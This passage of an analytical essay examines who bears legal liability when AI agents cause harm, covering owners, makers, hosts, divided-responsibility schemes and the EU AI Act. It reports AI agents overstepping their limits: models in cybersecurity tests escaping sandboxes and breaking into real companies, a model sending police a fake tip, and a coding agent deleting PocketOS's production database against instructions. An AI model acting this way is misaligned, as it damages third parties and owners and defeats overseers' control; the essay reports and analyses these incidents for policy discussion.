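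OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026.

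Meta's incident also involved Irregular. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving one of Meta's models internet access, and confirmed that the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. Google confirmed a similar breakout in September, which involved three companies according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

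No customer in these cases chose the task, wrote a careless instruction or left a password exposed, which removes most of the arguments for making the owner pay instead. But each company was running its own model, so it was both owner and maker, and someone who thinks owners should always answer for their agents would sue the same company. The incidents also resemble laboratory accidents more than defective products, because the companies were running tests without their usual safeguards. A European victim could not use the new directive against OpenAI over its research model, because the company never put it on the market.

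The 2026 incidents look like fairly strong negligence cases. OpenAI had a warning in May. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking for open connections beforehand and watching the test logs as they came in. These precautions are a small burden compared with the harm of a break-in at a stranger's company. The designer in Heckman and Wobbrock's example escaped liability because nobody could have foreseen that a burglar would get in and run the prototype. The 2026 break-ins were easier to foresee, because the agents got out by themselves while their makers were testing how well they could break into systems.

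The companies can share the blame with the testing firm. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dismissed this in an August letter about Meta's incident, calling misconfigurations by testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic made a promise about repairs and did not offer to pay, but its attitude is sensible for the company that chose the partner and supplied the model.

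Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. This shifted the explanation from how the company ran a test to how it built the models. Only the later explanation matters much for the agents customers use, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary work.

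Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in which the maker and the operator were different organisations. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing it. This time the operator had intended the model to have internet access, so Anthropic could reasonably argue that some of the blame lay elsewhere.

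### A hacking law written for people

Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reported in August that nobody was sure who was liable after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face unprompted. Prosecutors would have had a straightforward case if an OpenAI employee had done it by hand. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. Treating the agent as a tool makes OpenAI the one that entered Hugging Face's systems, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI meant to.

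Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could act in ways that would make a person a criminal, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more hopeful about civil claims. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, but that state tort law was flexible enough to deal with new situations (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission could also act against unfair or deceptive practices.

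Ohm seems right that the gap is mainly in criminal law. In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI had a guilty mind, but it would still have to prove carelessness and show losses that the law lets it recover. Ohm evidently did not think negligence law was enough, since he also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

### Lawsuits instead of rules

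The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, takes a similar view. On 29 September AI executives signed a White House statement of safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

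This policy depends on victims being able to win lawsuits. If Weil is right about the gaps, a company could cause serious damage and face neither a regulator nor a successful lawsuit. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make lawsuits easier. The proposals differ mainly in what the victim or prosecutor would have to prove.

The AI LEAD Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. This would end the old argument over whether software is a product or a service. Hawley argued at the September hearing that an agent is a product, and that if a reckless design crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

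Hawley's next bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, is about hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that the agent was able to hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. OpenAI was measuring its model's hacking ability and could hardly have denied knowing about it, so a case like Hugging Face's would depend on whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable.

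Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House, has proposed a bill that goes further, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on 7 October that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that the draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Of these proposals, it is the closest to what Ohm recommended. It also applies Bessent's remark literally, although Trahan and Bessent belong to different parties.

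A separate Senate draft could take some legal protections away from victims. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a federal duty of care for AI companies combined with a power to override state AI laws. American liability law comes mostly from the states, so the effect would depend on which state laws the final text displaced. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, is an obvious candidate for displacement. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), dated 2 December, still found essential gaps in liability for AI agents, "especially for AI model developers".

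### Places the maker never saw

The main objection to holding makers responsible is that they can't know where their agents will go. A word processor handles text and mouse clicks on its user's computer, but an agent may encounter any website, database or other agent on the internet. Heckman and Wobbrock thought it might be hard to blame a designer for not anticipating all the circumstances "into which an agent may wander". Agents that adapt to their owners are even harder to predict, because two identical copies may behave differently after a year with different people. Owners today also add their own instructions and tools.

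The law requires makers to foresee the kind of harm, not each host. This has become much easier since July 2026. OpenAI warned that its models could find and exploit weaknesses across multiple systems, and that many other companies' models would soon be able to do the same. A maker that releases a similar agent next year can't plausibly claim it never thought of a break-in. Each published incident raises the standard of care for the whole industry, which also gives companies a reason to publish less.

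Some harm will happen even when the maker has been careful. Suppose that one visit in 10,000 crashes a host's server and costs the host $20,000, an average of $2 a visit, and that the only way to prevent this adds $3 to the cost of each visit. Under the common test of negligence, the maker may leave the precaution out because it costs more than the damage it prevents. The hosts then bear the loss and have no claim. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

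Strict liability would make the maker pay the $2. The maker still wouldn't buy the $3 precaution, and shouldn't, but it would have to include the damage in its price. Owners who valued a visit at less than its full cost would stop sending the agent. The maker would also have a reason to look for a $1 precaution that no court would have known to demand. It would need to know only roughly how often servers crash, not which ones will, and a maker with millions of users can learn that from experience.

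This is a good reply to the objection, but it describes a stricter rule than most victims can use today, because American product liability still requires a defect. The European directive gives makers a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence.

Strict liability also suits some makers better than others. A volunteer who gives an agent away can't add $2 to the price, and might reasonably publish nothing rather than risk a bill for a hospital's losses. Even a large company can only set a price for the average host, because it can't tell, as the host can, whether the next server belongs to a hobbyist or runs an emergency room without backups.

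## The view that the host answers for what it runs

A host knows its own machines better than any maker can, and it has final control over everything that runs on them. It can end the program even if the owner is asleep and the maker doesn't know that this copy of the agent exists. If an agent is copying strangers' customer records at 10,000 an hour, a host that stops it after one hour instead of ten keeps 90,000 records from being stolen, which compensation paid a year later can't do.

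The host is also easy to find. Hugging Face didn't know at first who had broken into its systems. A victim can often trace the traffic to a hosting company well before anyone can identify the customer, who may have signed up under a false name or live where no court will help. The hosting company has a known address and money, some of it from that customer. If it had to pay for the damage, it would have a reason to check who its customers are and to respond to reports at any hour.

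The argument for holding the host responsible works only when someone other than the host is harmed. In the consultant's dispute, the client was the host, so holding the host responsible would leave the client with a broken server and no claim. The view makes more sense for the client's customers, whose orders were on that server and who had never heard of the consultant.

An agent can also have two hosts at once. Andrew Bird's agent ran on one computer and acted inside a gym's booking system on another. Only the booking company could have fixed the flaw, but it had no way to halt the agent. Whoever controlled the agent's computer could have done that. The argument about having the last word applies to the computer where the agent runs.

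### Running a model and renting out a computer

People often say that whoever "runs" an agent should answer for it, and the word can describe two quite different businesses. A company that operates a model chooses and loads it, sets its instructions and puts it to work. A company that rents out computers supplies a customer with processors and a network connection, and the customer decides what to load.

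*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 forum post, applies the claim only to operators. Anyone who deploys a model would be liable for what it does as if they had done it themselves, however careful they had been. Anthropic would be liable for Claude when it runs Claude on Google's hardware, and Google would be liable for Kimi, another company's model, if it ran Kimi on its own hardware. A private person who ran a DeepSeek model in a rented cloud would be liable for it, and the cloud company would not.

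The post argues that liability prevents the most harm when it falls entirely on the party best able to prevent that harm. Operators also couldn't escape liability by switching to an *open-weight* model, one that anybody can download and run. A commenter adds that under negligence law, a company that tests its model and finds a danger has created evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to test. If the company had to pay whether or not it knew about the danger, it would no longer have that reason to avoid testing.

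The post is less convincing about crime. Where an offence requires intent, it proposes that courts ask whether the AI had that intent and, if so, hold the company criminally liable. One commenter replies that if a dog bites someone, its owner should pay for the stitches, but that it would be "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim.

Other commenters expect operators to set up shell companies to absorb the liability, which is a serious problem for any rule that holds only the operator liable. A shell company with $100 in the bank can rent the same machine as a solvent company and do the same damage, leaving the cloud company as the only party with any money. Axios raises a similar problem about a business that builds an agent on an open model in the cloud, and leaves open who should pay if the agent harms another company.

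One of the forum's commenters would have the cloud company help enforce bans on models but would not make it pay for the harm they cause. A court could ban a model after a serious offence, and large computing centres would then have to scan for models with similar weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Another commenter objected that a business's product could become illegal overnight because a stranger had done something odd with the same model.

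### Carriers, publishers and hosts

The law has long dealt with companies that carry or store other people's material. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) describes the traditional distinction between carriers and publishers. A phone company is a carrier and isn't liable for what callers say, even if they plan a crime, whereas a newspaper is a publisher, which chooses its words and answers for them. Schneier complains that internet companies have claimed to be whichever suited them.

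In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Act, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, largely settles the matter in favour of hosts. It bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another" party. The protection applies even if the service knew about the material, but it has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

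Section 230 fits an agent's words fairly well but its actions badly. If somebody's agent posts a libel on a discussion site, the complaint against the site still concerns information that someone else supplied, even though a program typed it. But suppose an agent on a rented server deletes a stranger's database. The stranger's complaint is that the cloud company kept a destructive program running, not that it published anything. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, the statute doesn't shield services from liability for "activities unrelated to third-party content". The cloud company could reply that the agent's code is information from a customer, and courts have read the statute broadly, but this would stretch the meaning of "publisher" a long way.

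The European rule depends on what the host knows. Busch (2023) explains the version in the older e-Commerce Directive, which the Digital Services Act carried over into its Article 6. A host isn't liable for what a customer stores if it doesn't know that the material or activity is illegal, or if it acts quickly once it does know. It must also have stayed neutral. The Act's preamble withdraws the exemption from a host whose active role gives it knowledge of the material or control over it (Council of the European Union, 2022). A host that loses the exemption is liable only if the victim has a claim under some other law.

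This comes closer to covering a running program. The Act counts cloud computing as hosting, and its preamble mentions illegal activities as well as illegal content. A cloud company could therefore argue that it is exempt because it did not know a customer's agent was carrying out an illegal activity. The victim could answer that the exemption is for information a customer provides, and that the damage came from running the code, not storing it.

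The procedure suits stored material better than it suits agents. A notice should give the exact location of the illegal item, such as a web address, and the host's task is to remove the item or block access to it. A libellous page will still be there if the host takes a day to decide, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took about nine seconds. A notice also counts as giving the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Some images are easy to judge, but an agent probing a server for weaknesses could be attacking it or carrying out an inspection for the consultant, and the cloud company hasn't seen the consultant's contract.

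The neutrality test, however, works well for software agents. A company that rents out a bare machine is about as neutral as a host can be. HubSpot, which also supplies the templates for the agents it runs, would find it much harder to claim that it is only a host.

### When a service's output is its own

In 2026, a German court had to decide when a company goes from storing other people's material to speaking for itself. That January, Google's search box suggested the German word for "scam" to people who typed the name of Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop. Google's AI summary then said the business was known for dubious practices, described subscription traps, and linked the publisher to companies with which it had no connection. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

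Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information. German courts have long held that a search engine operator must act only after notice of an obvious violation, because nobody could use the internet without search engines and no operator could check every page. On 28 May the Munich I Regional Court (2026) refused to extend this rule to Google's summaries. The summaries had their own wording and structure, and people didn't need them to use the internet because ordinary links were enough. Above all, they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, so the publisher couldn't sue the people who wrote those pages.

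The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and denied Google the Article 6 exemption. It reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and "only it has influence over" what the AI offers and the algorithms behind it. Google also argued that users know to check AI answers against the links. The court compared these users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, since a newspaper answers for a false headline even if the article inside would have corrected it.

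The ruling is narrower than some commentary suggests. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and awarded the publisher no compensation. According to the official German text, LG München I (2026), such an order doesn't require fault, so the judges didn't have to decide whether Google had been careless. The ruling is also preliminary. Security Management (2026) reported that Google would appeal, but the law firm TCI Rechtsanwälte wrote in *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* that it wasn't known whether Google had done so within the one month allowed.

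Four days later a Berlin court reached nearly the opposite view of the same feature. A perfume company had sued because Google's AI answers listed cheap imitations of its brands. LG Berlin II (2026) held that the answers were merely a new format for search results, that users understood this, and that Google did not steer their content. The legal test was different, since a trade mark claim requires the defendant to have used the mark in its own commercial communication. The facts differed too, because other websites did compare the imitations with the brands, while the Munich summary contained invented claims. But the courts also disagree about control, which the Munich judges assessed by who shapes the algorithm and the Berlin judges by whose information goes into it.

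*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes German courts as converging on the Munich position and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Berlin decision doesn't fit that pattern. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the matter.

If the Munich reasoning survives, it should apply to actions at least as well as to words. Bird never told his agent to cancel a stranger's reservation, just as no website had written that the Munich publisher changed its name to avoid detection. In both cases the system produced the harmful part itself. But Google made, operated and owned the service, so the court did not need to separate those roles. If a small search company had produced the same summaries on rented servers, the firm renting them out would have had no influence over the algorithm, and the court held Google responsible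 because it had that influence. The ruling is therefore good support for holding operators responsible, but almost none for extending that responsibility to cloud companies.

### What cloud companies have to know

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces the proposal to executive orders from 2021 and 2023 on malicious cyber activity and AI. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes in *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use of U.S. Cloud* that foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have had to run identification programmes, similar to existing checks in other industries. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC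 Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

Even if the rule were enacted, a cloud company would learn only who its foreign customers are, not which agents they run. That would help a victim looking for an agent's owner, but it would do nothing about an American who rents a server under a false name.

US export controls deal more directly with the programs a host runs. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a cloud company may need a licence to train or run AI models for firms based in China. According to Kharon, which sells research on trade risks, this applies if the company has "knowledge" of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That knowledge can come from public information or from the customer. The rule does not cover an agent that only damages a competitor's server.

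Hosts' duties to act after notice mostly concern content. The US Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid report. The Digital Services Act requires all hosts, including cloud companies, to accept electronic notices and decide on them promptly. It also requires a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to tell the authorities, which might cover an agent interfering with a hospital. Courts can order a host to end a violation even when the exemption protects it from liability. None of these rules requires a cloud company to keep a list of the agents on its machines.

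### Private processes and new customers

There are good reasons for limiting hosts' liability. Suppose a cloud company makes $5 a month from a small customer whose agent has a one-in-100,000 chance each month of doing $1 million of damage. If the company has to pay for the damage, the customer will cost it an average of $10 a month, so it will raise the price or turn the customer away. A large firm with a long record and its own insurance will get a better offer, while a student with a new idea may get none, although nearly all such students are harmless.

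The cloud company could instead try to identify dangerous customers by inspecting what they run. Even if inspection worked, the company would have to read programs and data that may include medical records or a rival's trade secrets. The Digital Services Act rules out any general duty to monitor customers, and its preamble says the liability exemptions have allowed many new services to grow. Van de Kerkhof argues in *To Host or Not to Host* for narrowing the exemption, because hosts have become central to public debate and now have sophisticated content moderation systems. That is a fair point about a social network, but a much weaker one about a company that rents out bare machines and moderates nothing.

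Supporters of host liability can answer most of this by proposing that the host become liable only once it has been told of the harm. The cloud company could then leave its customers alone until somebody complained, and would have no reason to refuse new ones in advance. A victim who can see which machine an attack is coming from is also well placed to report it.

Making a host's liability depend on notice has its own problems. A host that risks a large bill for ignoring a complaint, but would lose only a small customer's fees by obeying it, will tend to switch the agent off first. Competitors would soon realize that they could use complaints to get a rival's agent switched off. The Digital Services Act offers some protection, since a notice must include a statement of good faith and the host must give its reasons to a customer it cuts off. Relying on notice also discourages a host from investigating,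 because what it finds can count as knowledge. Hosts can also be slow to respond. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that the publisher's lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February, a similar summary was still appearing on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February.

The Munich court was willing to consider a duty that begins when Google is notified of a violation, but it would not limit that duty to obvious violations, because Google could compare its summary with the sources. A cloud company usually has nothing to compare an agent's behaviour with, so limiting its duty to obvious violations seems reasonable. It should have to act quickly on a credible report of an obvious attack, but should not have to judge whether a customer's agent has exceeded its instructions.

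Under such a rule the host would pay for only part of the harm. If an agent does $40,000 of damage before the victim's report reaches the cloud company and another $60,000 while the company ignores it, the company would answer for the $60,000. The victim would have to recover the first $40,000 from the owner, the operator or the maker.

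## The view that responsibility is divided according to control

Some writers think each party should answer for the risks it was best placed to prevent. The owner chooses the agent's task and supplies the passwords, the maker shapes how the agent behaves, and the host decides what a visiting agent can do on its system. Each controls only some of the risks, so on this view no one party should bear all the responsibility. A rule that makes the host pay only for damage an agent does after a warning already divides responsibility in this way.

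### The cheapest precaution

The economic argument is that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the *least-cost avoider*. Suppose a cloud company's customers use coding agents whose mistaken deletions cost the average customer $60 a year. The customer could prevent them by paying an employee $200 a year to check every command. The agent's maker could prevent them with more training and testing, at $40 per customer. The cloud company could hold each deletion for two days so the customer can undo it, at $5 per customer.

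A customer who has to bear the loss will accept it, because checking costs more than the damage. A maker who had to pay would spend $40 to prevent the damage. The cloud company would prevent the same damage for $5, so it should be the one to pay. A well-informed customer might get the same result by offering the cloud company $5 for the delay, but most customers won't know about the risk until something goes wrong, and strangers have no chance to bargain.

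Who is responsible depends on the risk. If the agent writes insulting emails to the customer's clients, the cloud company can hardly tell them from ordinary business mail, and the maker is probably the least-cost avoider. If the customer tells the agent to send spam, the customer could have prevented it simply by not giving the instruction. The cloud company, the maker and the customer can therefore each be fully responsible for a different kind of harm caused by the same agent.

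Some harms can be prevented only if both the owner and the host take precautions. A limit on an agent's spending, for example, works only if the owner sets it and the host enforces it. If the host always pays for the loss, the owner has little reason to set the limit, so in such cases it makes more sense to split the loss between them by percentages.

This approach is difficult for a court to apply because the court has to estimate the cost of precautions that nobody took. The parties have to make the same guess in advance. A rule that the owner always pays may prevent less harm, but everyone can predict the result.

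Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes a simpler test that sorts agents into five levels by how much they decide for themselves. The user stays mostly liable at the two lowest levels, where the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision. Responsibility begins to shift to the developer at the third and fourth levels, and the developer bears most of it at the fifth. The proposal is based on British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself.

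The levels would be easier for a court to apply than a list of hypothetical costs. But Interface groups the parties into developers and users, which leaves out the host. An agent's level of autonomy also shows only who chose its steps, so it doesn't reflect the important choice an owner makes by giving a highly autonomous agent a password with full access.

### Four lists of responsibilities

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) includes the host when dividing responsibility. It discusses agents that work inside a user's account on someone else's platform, and mainly argues that platforms should have to admit agents that meet a certified standard. It would place responsibility on the party "best positioned to prevent, monitor, or control the relevant risk", and it sets out one way to do this.

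| Party | What it would mainly answer for |
|---|---|
| Agent provider (the maker) | Actions outside what the user authorised; unsafe automation under its control; privacy breaches by the agent; missing logs; misleading claims about compliance; ignoring withdrawn permissions or limits on traffic |
| Host platform | Excluding certified agents arbitrarily, or to favour its own products; refusing valid credentials; giving no recorded reasons for a refusal; carelessness in login checks or interface security |
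| Account holder (the owner) | Intentionally authorising a malicious agent; giving fraudulent instructions; using a compliant agent for unlawful ends; knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Independent certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews; unmanaged conflicts of interest; failing to update standards after a risk becomes known; ignoring its own published procedures |

Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model does not produce this allocation. The allocation also holds the parties to different standards. The maker answers for an agent that goes beyond its authorisation, apparently even if the maker was careful. The host answers only if it was careless about security, and the certifier only if its reviews were grossly negligent or corrupt. The owner answers only for things done intentionally or knowingly.

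The result is very lenient to owners. Andrew Bird, whose agent cancelled a stranger's place in a pilates class, did not intend the cancellation, so he would probably owe nothing. The maker would answer for an action that Bird had not authorised, and the booking company would answer for failing to check who was cancelling. But Bird didn't check the agent's plan, and a rule based on who could best prevent the harm should count that against him.

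The entries can also overlap. The maker and the booking company would both be responsible for the same lost place, and Zhang and Xu do not say what share each would bear. They propose supporting the scheme with insurance, fast dispute resolution and, for high-risk agents, a bond that the maker posts before certification.

### Answering for what one accepts

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, divides responsibility by a different test, based on promise theory. This is a way of analysing systems of independent actors, which may be people or programs. Its basic rule is that an actor can make promises only about its own behaviour. Someone who throws a ball can't promise that it will be caught, because that depends on the catcher. Burgess uses this rule to derive the *Downstream Principle*, which says that whoever receives something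 is responsible for accepting it.

In this analysis, an AI agent is a chain of such receivers. The language model receives a task and proposes a step. The software around the model, which Burgess calls the agent, receives the proposal and either carries it out or rejects it. Carrying it out sends a request to an outside tool or service, which allows or refuses it. The company that built the surrounding software answers for acting on the model's proposal, however bad it was, and for failing to reject a false result from a tool. The service answers for the access it allowed. The owner has the final responsibility, for having used the product.

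Zhang and Xu ask who could best have prevented the harm, while Burgess asks who could have refused. They differ most about the owner, who has the lightest duties in Zhang and Xu's scheme and the final say in Burgess's. Burgess adds that users have normally agreed to use a tool at their own risk, but admits that they may have done so long ago and without much thought.

The power to refuse is of little use to a party that cannot tell what it should refuse. If a shop's website lists a broken camera as new, a buyer's agent can reject the listing but may have no way of knowing that it is false. The shop could have avoided the problem simply by telling the truth. On a strict reading of the Downstream Principle, the buyer's side would still answer for believing the shop. Burgess does allow that evidence of a negligent policy on either side could shift the blame, and expects complicated cases to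 end in a compromise between several parties. The principle is useful for finding every point at which somebody could have stopped an agent, but it gives little help in deciding which of those people should answer for what the agent did.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to make such a division law. It mainly distinguishes the *provider* (roughly the maker), who develops a system and markets it under its own name, from the *deployer* (roughly a business owner), who uses it. Most of their duties concern *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or as safety components of regulated products. Regulators enforce these duties, but the division does not determine who compensates a victim.

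The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and have the system assessed against the Act's requirements. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a page of the European Commission's guide to the Act, lists the deployer's duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it. If they have reason to think it is dangerous, they must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. They must also make sure the input data is suitable and keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only as far as they control the data and the logs.

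Companies often change a system after buying it. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still hand over technical documents, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

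Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives a case where dividing responsibility by control works well. A company licenses a general chat system and uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company chose the new purpose, so it becomes the provider. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

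With agents, there may be no such choice. Suppose a manager asks a software assistant to clear a backlog of emails, and it starts ranking the job applicants it finds there. The assistant has moved into a high-risk area, but neither its maker nor the manager's company decided to change its purpose. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is not well suited to this situation. The test for a substantial modification doesn't help either, because it compares the changed system with the provider's initial assessment, which general-purpose systems usually lack.

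Agents that depend on each other's results create another problem, which Schnurr illustrates with a hospital. One AI system estimates how risky an operation will be for a patient, and a second uses the estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The second system may now miss patients who are getting worse, because it was tuned to the old estimates. Neither provider has made a substantial modification, and the hospital has not changed either system.

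The division also has no obvious place for a host that an agent merely visits. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with companies whose models, tools or services form part of the system. The booking company that Bird's agent visited would not have had such an agreement with the agent's maker, or known that it needed one.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery now start on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and national preparations as reasons for amending the Act.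 According to a presentation on the proposal in the files of the Council of the European Union, no AI system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that supplies car-rental firms. The case is a good test of all these rules because four companies were involved and two of them published their accounts. PocketOS was the owner, Cursor made the agent, Anthropic made the model inside it, and Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, was the host.

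In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes how an agent doing a routine job in a test copy of the company's system deleted a storage volume. The agent used an access token that PocketOS had created to manage web addresses, and PocketOS did not know the token could also delete live data. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. As far as Crane could tell, the only recent backups were on the same volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

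The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, though a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab reports in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company has since recovered the database and that PocketOS has all its data back. Railway keeps separate copies off site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Crane complained that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab lists kinds with narrower permissions that PocketOS could have chosen, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not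 make the choice obvious.

To compare the rules, suppose that the episode cost PocketOS $30,000 and the rental firms $20,000. The shares in the last row are also hypothetical.

| Rule | Who bears the $50,000 | What that party has most reason to change |
|---|---|---|
| The owner answers | PocketOS bears its own $30,000 and pays the rental firms $20,000 | Use narrow tokens, keep them away from agents, store a backup elsewhere |
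| The maker answers | Cursor pays it all, and may try to recover some from Anthropic | Block destructive commands until a person approves; train the model to check before it acts |
| The host answers | Railway pays it all | Delay deletions; make the power of each token clear |
| Responsibility is divided, with 40% for PocketOS and 30% each for Cursor and Railway | PocketOS bears $20,000, Cursor $15,000 and Railway $15,000 | Each has some reason to make its own changes |

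A host that had to act only after a complaint would have owed nothing, since the deletion was over before anyone could complain.

Railway could probably have taken precautions most easily. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to change their minds, and only deletions requested by programs took effect at once. A week after the deletion, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same delay for programs, which no court had ordered. The delay also protects customers from faulty scripts. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive responded to the news by writing that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, the company appeared to admit some culpability in its later account.

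PocketOS could also have taken cheap precautions. A backup with another company would have turned the lost weekend into a short interruption, and Crane advises other Railway customers not to rely on Railway's copies alone. Responsibility for the token is harder to assign. PocketOS could have picked a narrower one at no cost if it had understood the choice, but Railway could have explained the choice to every customer at once.

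Cursor would find it harder to recognise a dangerous request to every cloud company in the world. But Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems, and a company that advertises a precaution can't easily argue that it was too expensive. Anthropic is further removed. Crane puts off the question of what the model maker owed, and Burgess would hold Cursor responsible for acting on whatever the model proposed.

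The two schemes for dividing responsibility lead to different results for PocketOS. It would owe nothing under Zhang and Xu's table, because it neither meant any harm nor knowingly overrode a warning. Under the Downstream Principle, it had final responsibility for using the agent and had accepted the risks of Railway's service. A rule based on the cheapest precaution falls between these and seems fairer than either, since it would hold PocketOS responsible for the missing backup but not for failing to foresee everything the agent did. Brinsa points out that the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded its access. Cursor and Anthropic had the most control over whether it followed instructions, while PocketOS and Railway had the most control over what it could reach.

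### Several defendants and one victim

For the rental firms, dividing the bill could be worse than any of the simpler rules. A firm that lost $900 that weekend would have to collect $360 from PocketOS, $270 from Cursor and $270 from Railway. Each of the three would have a reason to argue that the others owed more, and few firms would hire a lawyer to settle that for $900. There are already some signs of this disagreement in the published accounts. Crane called the episode a Cursor failure and a Railway failure, while Abdelwahab stressed the agent's poor judgement and the breadth of the token.

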